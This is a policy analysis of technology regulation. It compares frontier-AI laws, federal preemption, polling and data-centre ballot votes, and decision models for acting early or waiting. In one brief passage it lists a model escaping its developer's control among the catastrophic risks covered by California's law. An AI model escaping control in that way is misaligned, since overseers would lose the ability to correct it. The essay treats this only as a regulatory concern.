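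### Self-driving cars

California requires a self-driving car company to get separate state permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering the cars to the public. A second state agency controls paid rides. Arizona requires much less. The federal road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems since June 2021. It relaxed this requirement in 2025, giving companies five days to report the most serious crashes.

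These reports let researchers compare automated cars with human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in a peer-reviewed article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without anyone behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars' crash rates with estimates for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

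The authors work for Waymo, and the figures for human drivers need adjusting because people do not report every minor crash. But companies must report crashes to the government, which makes it harder for Waymo to leave out the bad ones, and modest errors in the adjustments could not explain such large differences. The mileage is still too low to compare death rates. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average fewer than one over this distance.

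The law clearly helped produce the evidence, but its effect on safety is uncertain because Kusano and his colleagues compared software with human drivers, not regulated software with unregulated software. Waymo's cars also performed well in Phoenix, under Arizona's lighter rules, which suggests that California's permits are not essential to a safe service. However, Waymo uses much the same technology everywhere, so precautions taken to satisfy California may also have protected people in Arizona. Permits can also improve safety by letting a state take a company off the road, as California did with Waymo's rival Cruise in 2023. A study of Waymo alone would miss that benefit because Waymo kept operating.

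A better test would track the same company's crash rate before and after a state changed its rules, and compare it with the rate in states that didn't. Serious crashes are rare, so the study would need several companies and far more driving. The existing crash data are a good reason to let a company with Waymo's record expand, but not to abolish the reports that established that record.

### Frontier models in three states

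California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common elements. Illinois adopted SB 315 after California adopted SB 53. The table compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, as amended. The 10²⁶ threshold refers to the number of calculations used to train a model.

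| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Developers of such models earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents; register with a new state office |
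| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

California's law uses numerical thresholds, so a company can't escape it by describing its product differently, as it can with New York City's hiring law. The law concerns catastrophic risks, and La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists examples including expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons, serious cyberattacks that a model carries out autonomously, and a model escaping its developer's control. A company's safety framework must explain how it handles such risks, but the company decides what to promise, and the state does not prescribe a test or an acceptable level of danger.

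*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed to harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use in writing later laws. On this view, the law could be valuable even if it prevented nothing in its first year. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic or to the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not entirely independent.

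Someone with the expertise to judge the evidence still has to review it. More than a year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* treats basic questions as open, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also calls for California to improve its ability to evaluate models. Until the state does so, officials may miss problems, as New York City staff did when they read 32 audits and noticed only one.

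Employees could report some of what officials miss, but California's AI law protects fewer of them than its supporters wanted. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The main protection covers staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a dangerous result may have to rely on weaker general laws. In an earlier article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell attributed the broader weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

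Unclear wording in a company's framework contributed to an early dispute over SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were required only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

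The fines may also be too small. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum at which the main duties apply, takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. If following its framework meant delaying a valuable model by a month, it could lose far more than a single fine, though several violations could bring several fines. The penalty is better suited to enforcing reporting rules, because filing a report on time costs little and a public finding that the company had hidden an incident would embarrass it.

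California has since added other duties. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws of September 2026. One creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other creates a state register of auditors with standards for their independence. These laws could help prevent companies from choosing lenient auditors, provided the state removes bad auditors from the register. Another new law, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

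California has been more prescriptive about children. SB 1119, signed on 10 September, covers chatbots designed to sustain a relationship with the user. Before offering a new one to children, a company must assess the risks and document measures to reduce them. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that, by default, a child can use the chatbot for no more than an hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Officials can check a time limit much more easily than a promise to manage catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether two hours is the right limit, or whether children will switch to another chatbot.

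### Attempts to override state law

Congress could override these laws by statute, which is known as preemption, but has so far declined to do so. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Trump administration then tried other means. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, the president told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws such as Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.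 None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and none repeals a state law.

Federal pressure can block state AI rules even when no law is repealed. In a February 2026 letter, the White House told a leading Republican in Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier models. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter may not have been the only reason, but a study that counted only laws struck down by courts would miss any bill that legislators abandoned because they expected a fight.

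The arguments for a single national law are strongest for ordinary products. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, pointed out that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that figure depends on its assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

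These arguments are weaker for frontier models because the main duties fall on large developers, and California and New York use the same thresholds. Where deadlines differ, a company can usually satisfy both states by meeting the shorter one. Conflicting definitions of an incident would be more troublesome and might justify a common federal form or a single place to report.

Preemption is also risky if Congress replaces the state laws with little or nothing. A House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have suspended state rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If a danger appeared in the first month, states could not respond unless Congress acted.

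The Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January, which has changed the direction of the debate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democratic sponsor of the main House bill is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. California's and New York's laws therefore stood as of early December. The president, who has resisted AI regulation, could still veto a federal replacement, which would leave the states in charge for longer.

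### Laws written early

Lawmakers who act early often have to revise their laws. A revision can be reasonable if it adapts a law to technology that has changed, but it can also just reduce companies' obligations. The two are easy to confuse when both are called reform.

The EU AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, sorted systems mainly by their use. For instance, software that selected job applicants was high-risk, while a spam filter was not. A model like the one behind ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme, because the same model could select applicants and filter spam. Legislators therefore added separate duties for general-purpose models before they adopted the act in 2024. All developers of such models must document them, and those whose models pose the greatest risks must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These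 duties have applied since August 2025.

The original proposal missed what soon became the most important kind of AI, which supports the objection that early rules regulate the wrong things. But the legislators filled the gap within two years, before the act took effect, by amending the existing bill. They would probably have needed longer if they had started from nothing after ChatGPT appeared.

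The act's rules for high-risk uses were due to start applying in August 2026, but the technical standards setting out how companies should comply were not ready. The EU postponed the rules for uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Job applicants in Europe will therefore wait 16 months longer for protection against badly tested hiring systems. Companies that prepared on time have paid for work that less diligent competitors could put off.

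The EU had set a fixed date for duties that depended on unfinished standards, so the postponement does not by itself show that it acted too early. Lawmakers could instead start each duty a set time after the relevant standard appears, although companies that help write the standards would then have a reason to delay them. The amending law relaxed parts of the act but also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The postponement will fix the problem only if the new dates hold.

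China moved faster with its rules on "deep synthesis", meaning media that algorithms generate or alter. The rules are dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, and took effect the following January. Officials had been thinking mainly of deepfakes, but their definition was broad enough to include generated text and dialogue, so it already covered chatbots. Providers had to label certain synthetic content and verify users' identities.

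The regulator nevertheless decided that chatbots needed separate rules. It published a draft in April 2023 and had final measures in force by 15 August. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate, which no developer of a large model could do. Under the final version, they must take effective steps to improve accuracy, and models that they do not offer to the public are exempt. China's example shows that an agency can fix early rules within months if it can rewrite them without a legislature. But the agency also requires chatbots to respect the state's political values, and critics have few ways to challenge it, so the speed comes from a system that many countries would not want to copy.

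In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators delayed it, and in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The original law never took effect, so nobody knows whether its requirements would have reduced discrimination or how much they would have cost.

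## Surveys, votes and protests: what public acceptance can control

The public can restrain a technology without a national law. Customers can refuse to buy it. Workers can refuse to build it, as when about a dozen Google employees resigned in 2018 over the Pentagon drone contract. Neighbours can block a company's proposed building site, and voters can remove the officials who approved it.

In *Social Acceptance of Renewable Energy Innovation*, Wüstenhagen, Wolsink and Bürer (2007) tried to explain why wind farms met local opposition in countries where most people liked wind power. They distinguished acceptance by society, by the local community and by the market. Residents near a site care about who gains, who decides and whether they trust the developer, while market acceptance depends on customers and investors. A technology can have one kind of acceptance and lack the others. In the United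 States in 2026, chatbots had many customers, but few people were willing to live near a data centre, and most thought AI was developing too fast.

### What people tell pollsters about AI

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Other polls that year ranged from half of voters, reported in September (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026), to 71% of Americans (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In February the figure was 63%, with another 16% unsure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Pollsters use different samples and answer choices, so a gap of a few points between their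 polls means little.

Opinion is similar in other rich Western countries. The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September, when some industry leaders were also calling for a slowdown. Between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). About half favoured a pause in developing more powerful AI, from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* calls this a majority, which the figures barely justify.

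Worldwide surveys are less gloomy. Pew questioned over 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. In the median country, 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 41% were equally concerned and excited, according to IOL's *IA vai roubar empregos?* (2026). Yet *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey, also of 37 countries, in which optimism outweighed concern. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) suggests how both could be true, because excitement and nervousness are now nearly equal worldwide and the same people often feel both. Poll results will therefore depend on whether the questions are about hopes or fears.

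### When the question names a cost

Many survey questions let people ask for safety without giving anything up. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also wanted economic growth. The pollster David Byler, quoted in Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025), thinks regulation is popular partly because most people do not work in AI and do not think restricting it would harm them.

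Some pollsters do mention the possible drawbacks of caution. Public First asked about lost benefits and, in a separate question, about falling behind other countries. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) gives the British and Canadian answers to the second question. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a question that set caution against competition with China.

| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result | Reported by |
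|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% | Los Angeles Times |
| Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | Pause because AI is already good enough, or continue for significant benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue | Irtafax |
| Public First, same dates | Adults in Britain and Canada | Whether their country may fall behind in return for safety | 53% accept | Magyar Nemzet |
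| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered US voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% and 20% | Fox News |

Support for caution looks weaker when the alternative is "significant benefits". But the questions also differ in other ways, since someone can think AI is moving too fast and still not want a pause. Mentioning China did little to reduce support for caution in the Fox News poll, perhaps because being "careful" doesn't commit anyone to a particular delay. When the trade-off was more explicit, nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters told Public First that the United States must not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Yet slightly more of them favoured a pause (44%) than continued development (40%).

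Americans as a whole seem to have conflicting wishes about the pace of AI development. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports on a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September 2026. Most thought the country had to develop AI faster than China, but the general preference was to slow AI down, and very few people wanted to stop it completely, so a politician could cite the poll for or against a pause.

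None of these questions measures what people would give up for safety, as a conjoint experiment would. The sponsor of a poll also matters. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that in 2023 the AI Policy Institute presented voters with five versions of the argument that America should build superintelligence before China, and found little support for it. But the institute favours a cautious approach to AI, and it chose the questions.

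People agree much less on who should regulate AI. In another of the institute's 2023 polls, 82% did not trust technology executives to do it, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Yet when voters had to choose a regulator in a December 2025 Fox News poll, the industry came first with 28%, just ahead of state governments and Congress. In early 2026, 63% doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and Fox News says that figure has barely changed since 2023. Legislators therefore have public support for regulating AI, but these polls give them little guidance on who should do it.

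Trust in a foreign power to regulate AI partly reflects whether people like that power. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covers 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries, surveyed between February and May. A median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. Among Peruvians, 57% of those who viewed China favourably trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those who did not. The EU came first in 2025, but Pew surveyed a different set of countries that year, so the change does not show that anyone changed their mind.

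### Robots and self-driving cars

Fear of self-driving cars has risen and fallen without much relation to the cars' safety. The American Automobile Association (AAA) asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in one. The share who said yes rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. During the same period, Waymo was building up the good safety record described earlier. The AAA thought the rise in 2023 probably came from well-publicised crashes of cars that still needed a driver, in which the drivers had relied too much on driver-assistance features.

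Europeans also grew warier of robots in the 2010s. The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys found that 70% viewed robots positively in 2012 and 64% in 2014. The figure was 61% in 2017, although by then the question also mentioned artificial intelligence. Gnambs and Appel (2019), in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed all three surveys and found that attitudes had worsened particularly towards robots in the workplace.

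Widespread fear has not stopped robotaxis from finding customers. By April 2025, Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week, even though 61% of respondents in AAA's latest survey were afraid of self-driving cars. A company needs only enough willing passengers in the few cities it serves. Refusing to ride also does not protect pedestrians and cyclists, who share the road with the cars whether or not they trust them.

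In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed an empty Waymo driverless car and set it on fire. Protesters burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Waymo temporarily withdrew from the area. But the Los Angeles protests were against immigration raids, so the fires are poor evidence of what residents thought about driverless cars. A few dozen people can also destroy a car that thousands of others are happy to use. Vandalism raises an operator's costs, but the operator doesn't learn from it what to make safer, and Waymo continued to expand.

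Protest worked better against armed police robots. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let the police kill with remotely controlled robots carrying explosives, as a last resort when lives were at risk. Residents and civil liberties groups objected, protesters gathered at city hall, and the story spread around the world. A week later the board barred lethal use for the time being and sent the policy back to a committee.

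Public opposition in San Francisco worked before police had used a robot to kill anyone. This was possible because a 2021 California law required elected officials to decide in public whether police could use military-style equipment. Without that requirement, residents might not have heard of the policy until officers used it.

### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a slightly higher count of 44 successful restrictions. Ohio alone had 21.

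The New Republic's headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is exaggerated, because these were local votes and many of the measures were narrower than a ban. The most common type of measure capped a centre's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some paused approvals for a period such as 180 days. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Two Ohio towns, Urbana and Hubbard, passed outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people, which voted against compulsory public hearings for large industrial projects.

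The score of 40 to 1 overstates how united the country is. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so many of the votes took place where opponents had already organised. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of Ohio adults opposed a data centre in their community. Where restrictions were on the ballot, they won much more support, with 79% of the vote in Sunbury and 87% in Perry, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Still, opposition is widespread. In a national exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre where they lived, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

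In the same exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Commentators often quote the combined 56%, but nearly nine in ten voters gave the cost of living one of those two ratings, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. The exit-poll reports from NBC and CBS aren't independent evidence, because the major networks and the Associated Press shared a single polling operation.

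Voters were mostly worried about their neighbourhoods and electricity bills. Ohio residents told WVXU that they feared higher power prices, noise, pollution, heavy water use and officials who kept projects secret. Dislike of AI itself probably played some part. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. But a 25-megawatt cap applies equally to a data centre that streams films and one that trains a frontier model, and it has no effect on how the model behaves.

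The measures may not reduce the amount of computing much. Ohio projects that already have permits will largely go ahead, and other states' laws often protect earlier approvals too. Owners of existing data centres could gain, since they will face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents. Some analysts expect developers to move to other states, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Local votes could slow frontier AI only if so many places adopted limits that developers ran short of sites or power.

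The threat of losing office can influence policy more widely than a vote in one town. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres, although the campaign group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some. He then lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. Abbott's change of position is better evidence of public pressure than his defeat, because Democrats won across the country in an election dominated by prices. Members of both parties in Washington are now preparing AI bills, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

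### Whether people fear the right things

Public pressure is useful as a safety control only if people object more strongly to more dangerous things. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (Science, 1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr looked for such a pattern. He inferred what people accepted from what they did, comparing an activity's risk of death per hour with its benefit in money. He concluded that people accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them, such as a power supply. He also estimated that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

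People may live with a risk because they do not know about it or have no alternative, so they have not necessarily accepted it, though Starr assumed they had. For example, a pedestrian who crosses in front of a robotaxi has not necessarily agreed to share the street with it. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) and found that they considered many existing risks too high.

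The psychologist Paul Slovic explained more of the pattern in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had people rate hazards on many qualities, and found that these largely reduced to two. A hazard scores high on *dread* if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. It scores high on *unfamiliarity* if it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths much more closely than the public's did. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, and X-rays 22nd. Experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh.

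Slovic also argued that an accident can matter as a signal of future accidents. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families because people understand trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system makes people suspect that worse will follow. This reaction is reasonable if the accident reveals a fault that could recur on a larger scale, as is possible when thousands of robots run the same software. It is misleading if the accident is memorable but engineers learn nothing new from it.

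Public opposition to a technology can leave people exposed to a more familiar but more dangerous one, as happened with nuclear power. Our World in Data, a research publisher, estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that coal causes about 25. Austria finished a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, but in a 1978 referendum 50.5% voted against starting it, and it never ran. Germany began closing its reactors after Fukushima and shut the last three in 2023. In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that the German closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution as power stations burned more coal.

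Genetically modified food is a similar case. In Pew surveys published in 2015, 88% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science said such food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. Americans still ate a great deal of it, mostly unlabelled. In 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well until 1999, when the chains dropped it because of a public controversy over modified food, although the purée had not become more dangerous.

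Chatbots show the opposite mismatch, because people use them heavily while saying they distrust AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while daily users rose from 14% to 21%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Gallup (2026) both report that views of AI became more negative over roughly the same period. Unfamiliarity does not explain this well. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI monthly, yet worry had risen more among the young than among voters as a whole.

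People who distrust a product may still use it because it is convenient, or because their classmates and colleagues use it and they would fall behind without it. Sales are therefore a poor sign that people think a product is safe. Customers also have little reason to punish a developer for dangers that mainly affect strangers.

### Consent and fairness

Some opponents would object to a technology even if they accepted the experts' estimate of its risk. An estimate of expected deaths leaves out who bears the danger, who profits and whether anyone asked the people affected. Starr found that people accept greater risks when they choose them than when the risks are imposed, which makes sense if they value having a choice as well as avoiding death. Many opponents of genetically modified crops disliked the power of seed companies, an objection that no study of food safety could settle.

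Data centre campaigners want protection from pollution and a real say in whether companies build the facilities near them. Mother Jones traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from xAI's facility and the lack of public oversight. A company could cut emissions to a safe level without giving campaigners that say. It might do better by paying for its own power supply, publishing its plans early and sharing the revenue, since these respond to complaints about fairness and secrecy.

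Consent is a harder standard to apply when a decision affects people who cannot vote on it. If a town rejects a data centre, the company may build it in a poorer town with less power to refuse. For a frontier model, almost everyone might bear some of the risk, including people in countries with no influence over the developer. Neither a referendum in California nor a company's sales figures would show that those people consent. Even those who can vote may be closely divided, as in Austria, where a margin of about 30,000 votes decided the fate of the Zwentendorf nuclear plant.

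## Decision models: acting now or waiting for evidence

Lawmakers who regulate a technology early may target the wrong danger, but if they wait until its harm is obvious, people and companies already depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). For example, a city can easily keep delivery robots out before they arrive. Once local shops have sold their vans and rely on the robots, a ban also hurts customers who cannot leave home.

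Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, as Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) note in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. He doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's effects well, so he looked for ways to make mistakes easier to correct. In his view, decision-makers should prefer choices whose failures show up quickly and are easy to reverse, and they should keep alternatives available. For example, a regulator could admit robotaxis one city at a time, and a hospital could keep enough trained staff to work without its diagnostic software. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) similarly favours funding several different designs of AI, because a regulator who finds the dominant one harmful can do little if nobody has developed another.

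Keeping alternatives alive costs money, and no amount of money can make some choices reversible, such as publishing a model's weights.

The pacing problem is easy to confuse with Collingridge's dilemma. Larry Downes gave the best-known statement of the pacing problem in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), where he wrote that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it still would not know which effects of a new technology to prevent. Letting an agency update technical rules helps with slow lawmaking, whereas ignorance of a technology's effects calls for testing and monitoring.

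### Precaution and permission

The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong form. The standard weak form is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Under the strong form, anyone who wants to introduce a technology must first show that it is safe. A government following the weak form could require developers to test whether their models help people make biological weapons, even though no one has yet used a model to make one. A government following the strong form would forbid each model until its developer had shown that it gave no such help.

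The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong principle forbids every option, including the ban itself. If a government keeps self-driving cars off the road until someone proves them safe, people will die in crashes that those cars would have avoided. Defenders reply that the principle should apply only to a narrow class of dangers. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, for example, would restrict it to cases where nobody can give reliable probabilities, one option could end in an unacceptable disaster, and people would gain relatively little by taking the risk. Sunstein also accepts a version limited to catastrophes. People disagree about whether frontier AI meets Gardiner's last condition, because someone who expects AI to cure major diseases will not think the gain from going ahead is small.

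Sunstein's objection does not apply to the weak version, but critics object that this version is too vague to guide anyone. It requires a government not to wait for proof, but does not specify how much to spend or which measures to take. It still rules out the common argument that a regulator must do nothing until scientists are certain.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies without asking permission, unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. Thierer thinks officials who regulate in advance are guided by worst cases that mostly never happen. Trial and error also produces knowledge that no one could have had beforehand, and people have repeatedly adapted to technologies that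 alarmed them at first. The harm from a mistaken ban is hard to see because people don't know which products it prevented.

Early AI laws give this argument some support. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) note that a 2018 California law covered undisclosed bots in sales and elections, and a 2019 Illinois law covered AI evaluation of video interviews. Both laws covered far less than what AI could do five years later. A rule can also hinder work on the problem it is meant to solve. They cite evidence that more complex models may be easier to align (to make do what their users intend). If so, a cap on model size would slow safety research as well as other AI development.

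Critics reply that dealing with problems as they arise works only if the first problem is survivable. Thierer makes an exception for harms that are probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. This removes much of the disagreement, since few advocates of precaution want a licence for every new app, but the two sides still differ over unlikely catastrophes. A pandemic with a 5% chance of happening would fail Thierer's test because it is not probable, although most people would give up a great deal to avoid that risk.

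### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and better information is expected, waiting has value even to a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk, because it keeps the option open. Their example was building on wild land, which no one can fully restore.

The same reasoning can favour delaying a rule. Companies that have paid to comply cannot get their money back, and established firms may come to like a rule that keeps competitors out. Bryan and Teodoridis cite American nuclear power as an example. Engineers were studying dozens of reactor types in the 1950s, but by 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light-water reactors then came to dominate worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for efficiency or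 safety. Bryan and Teodoridis blame the early rules for this, and say that engineers are only now returning to alternatives such as molten-salt reactors.

But if the harm is irreversible, waiting closes off an option too. After a dangerous pathogen is released, a government that delayed action can no longer choose to prevent the release. The decision therefore depends on whether the rule or the harm would be harder to undo. A duty to report accidents is easy to repeal, so there is little reason to postpone it. There is more reason to be sure before banning a whole line of research, because a ban may scatter the teams who understand it.

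### A worked example

A government believes a new technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. An early rule would prevent the harm but would cost 10 whether or not the danger is real. If the government simply waits, it loses nothing if the technology is safe and 60 if it is dangerous, for an average loss of 12.

The government could also monitor the technology at a cost of 1. In 70% of dangerous cases monitoring gives a warning in time, and the government then imposes the rule for 10. In the other 30% the warning comes too late and it loses 60. The average cost is

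1 + 0.2 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60) = 6.

Monitoring is the cheapest of the three options, mainly because the technology is safe four times out of five, and in those cases the government spends 1 instead of 10.

If the loss is 1,000 instead of 60, the early rule still costs 10, but waiting costs 200 and monitoring costs 62.4. Nearly all of the monitoring cost comes from the 6% chance that the technology is dangerous and nobody notices in time. The table shows how the choice changes with other figures.

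| Loss if harm occurs | Warning in time | Cost of a late rule | Early rule | Wait | Monitor | Cheapest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 60 | 70% | 10 | 10 | 12 | 6 | Monitor |
| 60 | 20% | 10 | 10 | 12 | 11 | Early rule |
| 60 | 70% | 40 | 10 | 12 | 10.2 | Early rule |
| 1,000 | 70% | 10 | 10 | 200 | 62.4 | Early rule |
| 1,000 | 97% | 10 | 10 | 200 | 8.9 | Monitor |

With a loss of 60, monitoring is better than the early rule if warnings arrive in time in more than 30% of dangerous cases. With a loss of 1,000, warnings must arrive in time in more than 96% of those cases. Few monitoring systems are that good, and none would help if the disaster came without warning.

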